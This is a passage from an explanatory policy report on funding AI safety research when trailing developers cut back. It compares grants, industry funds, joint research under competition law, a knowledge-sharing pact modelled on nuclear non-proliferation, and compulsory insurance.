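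The industry's own fund is smaller. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies set up to work together on safety. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the fund as worth more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum took over managing the fund after the organisation running it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists two rounds of grants and says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

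Private donors can match or exceed these programmes. Redwood Research, a non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That grant is about as large as the entire Alignment Project.

Stan reports that the next wave of such donations depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. If investors lost confidence in AI, donors might have less to give just as weak developers were cutting their own research. Government grants could be steadier, although ministers cut budgets too.

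Grants to universities and non-profits can limit the harm when a trailing developer tapers its safety research, though they do not stop it from doing so. A developer that closes its research group can still use the results that grant holders publish, and the researchers it lays off can apply for grants. Grant holders' main disadvantage is limited access to models. An academic with £450,000 can study small public models thoroughly, but can study a leader's unreleased system only if the leader allows it.

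A fund could also pay trailing developers directly for research they publish. These developers have researchers who have trained large models, and unfinished models that academics lack. The fund would need to make sure it was paying for extra work, since a developer could use the grant to replace its own spending. One simple rule would be to match each dollar the developer spent above its average for the previous three years. But a developer whose spending was falling would get nothing under that rule, so it might be better to pay it for a specific project.

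### Joint research and competition law

Developers could share the cost directly by doing research together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several forms of cooperation: testing each other's models, reporting incidents and near misses to one another, exchanging alignment methods, building models for safety tests, and sharing computing power. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems.

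Sharing computing power would help trailing developers most. Felstead argues that it could keep smaller developers from neglecting safety for lack of resources. A leading developer might agree to share because it would get the research results too, but it would want to make sure its partner didn't use the chips to train a competing model.

The leaders have begun to work together more closely. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the same three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early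 in 2027.

Cooperation among three leaders can exclude the developers that most need help with safety research. Trailing developers can use the methods of the leaders' joint body for free if it publishes them, but the gap between them and the leaders could widen if it shares them only with members. Its standards could also require tests that only large companies can afford.

Competition law generally permits rivals to do research together, but calling an agreement research does not make it legal. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the government of a venture in advance pay ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they lose a lawsuit over it. Joint work on finding deception in models would be easier to defend than an agreement on release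 dates.

Felstead identifies four main antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint research project could lead to such sharing if, for example, researchers learned about a rival's next model while testing its safeguards. Developers could reduce this risk by giving the information only to a small team or an independent evaluator.

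A joint research programme can reduce research as well as increase it, because each member no longer has to worry that a rival will make a discovery first. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the big American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting this.

Uncertainty about the law may still prevent useful projects. American regulators' guidelines for cooperation between competitors applied only until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what AI companies could do together on safety. Felstead proposes both new guidance and legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research. He notes that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action could deter developers, although outsiders can't easily tell how often a company that blames the law simply doesn't want to cooperate.

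European law supports some joint research. According to a 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". The regulation's automatic exemption generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, so the three leaders would probably have to justify a joint project on its own merits, while two trailing developers could qualify more easily.

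### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

A leader could also offer a trailing developer something in return for leaving the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact between two states. Each can do research, which sometimes produces discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. A state that makes enough discoveries reaches a decisive form of AI.

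Under the pact, the trailing state stops its research on that technology. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one with the trailing state, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both return to racing. The trailing state gets new technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is sure to finish first and no longer risks harm from accidents in its rival's research.

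Whether the two states agree to share depends on the size of the gap between them. A trailing state that is very close may prefer its chances in a race, while a leader that is very far ahead may see no need to share anything. In one numerical example, the two sides agree only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the trailing state would rather race, and at three or more, the leader refuses to share.

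If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, however, a state that is far enough behind stops racing even without a pact. If accidents would do enough damage, the leader will share technology with a rival that is far behind, just to keep it from doing its own research.

Paying the trailing state in cash might seem simpler, but Stafford and Trager show how it can fail:

1. The leader pays, and the trailing state stops its research.
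2. The gap grows, because the leader keeps making discoveries and shares none of them.
3. Eventually the trailing state is too far behind to return to the race, so the leader no longer needs to pay.
4. The trailing state expects this and starts racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader expects that in turn, and the deal collapses before it starts.

A single large payment has a different problem, because the trailing state can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems because it keeps the trailing state strong enough to return to the race if the leader cheats. But cash works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing technology doesn't.

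A pact doesn't always require each side to see everything the other does. Even if the trailing state can do secret research, the pact can last when the decisive technology is far off or accidents would do great harm, because cheating then isn't worthwhile. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at regular intervals.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without such weapons objected to agreeing not to build them for nothing in return, so the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit, since military alliances also reassured many countries. Some studies find that countries receiving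 civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

A pact between AI companies could let a trailing developer sell products based on a leader's older methods if it gave up training its own most advanced models. The trailing developer could keep doing safety research on the methods it received. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't include investment in safety research, but they expect that removing a competitor would also reduce the pressure to cut that investment.

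Companies would find this agreement harder to make than states would. A leader that rewarded a rival for not competing could easily break competition law, even if both wanted to reduce risk, so lawmakers would probably have to authorise the agreement. The trailing developer would also need to stay capable of racing, or its threat to race would stop being credible. But investors might not pay for computing power and staff that it had promised not to use.

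### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could make developers share the cost of safety research without government funding. They would all pay premiums to insure against catastrophic accidents, and the insurer could spend some of the money on research that reduced its claims. Trout proposes this for the largest AI developers.

Insurance also gives a developer less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers can respond by making the developer pay part of the cost, charging more for riskier behaviour, inspecting precautions or refusing to insure. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the loss of caution.

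Insurers in other industries have a mixed record on safety. Trout cites cases in which they enforced safety rules, spread good practices and paid for research. He also cites critics who found insurers underpricing policies to win customers, or encouraging companies to comply superficially and hide information that could be used in lawsuits. A mandate that let developers choose the most lenient insurer would probably lead to the same failures.

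Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Competing insurers would face the same problem as competing developers, since an insurer that paid for a new safety method would also reduce its rivals' claims. An insurer that covered every major developer would keep all those savings. A mutual could return any surplus to the developers, including the trailing ones.

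He would limit the mandate to catastrophic risks, which insurers usually exclude and customers do little to discourage. He would also bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up only to insure itself. Otherwise, a developer with a rich parent company could meet the requirement by moving money within the group, without having to contribute to joint research.

Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American law requires reactor operators to carry liability insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds one plant's cover, all operators have to contribute. Each therefore has a financial reason to care about the safety of the others. But nuclear engineers understood how reactors could fail much better than anyone understands how a highly capable AI system might fail, so it is harder to set premiums or choose research for AI.

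An insurer would probably secure a minimum of safety, well below what is best for society, because it counts only the claims it would have to pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $500 billion of harm and the policy pays at most $20 billion. A method that made the catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely would save the insurer an expected $20 million and society $500 million. The insurer would pay for the method only if it cost less than $20 million. Public grants could pay for research that costs more than that but less than $500 million.

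Premiums could also be hard on trailing developers. A flat premium of $50 million a year would be about 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $47 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. A developer worried about survival might then cut research or precautions that the insurer couldn't easily check. Risk-based premiums would be fairer if weaker models were less dangerous, but developers with poor precautions would pay the most, and they may also be the ones short of money.

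One solution would be to separate the two costs, so that each developer pays for its own risk through its premium and contributes to joint research in proportion to its revenue. A very small developer would then pay little for research. If it still couldn't afford insurance, it might have to stop building the most advanced models. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fewer competitors would lower the risk, though customers would lose a choice.

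A mutual insurer could give developers a new reason to close their own safety groups, since they would already be paying for joint research. Closing them would count as tapering under the definition used here, but the public might lose little if the insurer hired the researchers and published their work. Each developer would still need some safety staff to apply the results, and the insurer could make keeping them a condition of cover.

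### Who pays and who benefits

Paying a trailing developer for published research has an advantage over general support because the payment needn't help the developer catch up. Grants are also the easiest option to expand, since they don't require a change in competition law or a new insurer. Insurance could raise money from every covered developer, but a national mandate would apply to foreign developers only if they did business in the country.

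| Measure | Who pays | Does it reach trailing developers? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | Governments or cloud providers | Yes, but it may make the race more dangerous | Models by Jensen and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| Tax credits | Taxpayers | Those making losses benefit only if the government pays cash | Legal and economic arguments |
| Public grants | Governments, companies and donors | Mostly as users of published results | 60 Alignment Project awards, too recent to judge |
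| Industry fund | Four large companies and donors | Mostly as users of published results | Two rounds of small grants |
| Joint research | The participating developers | Only if the leaders include them or publish | An exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Knowledge-sharing pact | The leader, by giving up some of its advantage | Yes, if the gap is the right size | Stafford and Trager's model and the nuclear treaty |
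| Compulsory insurance | All covered developers, through premiums | Yes, but premiums may weigh most on weak ones | Mixed results in other industries |
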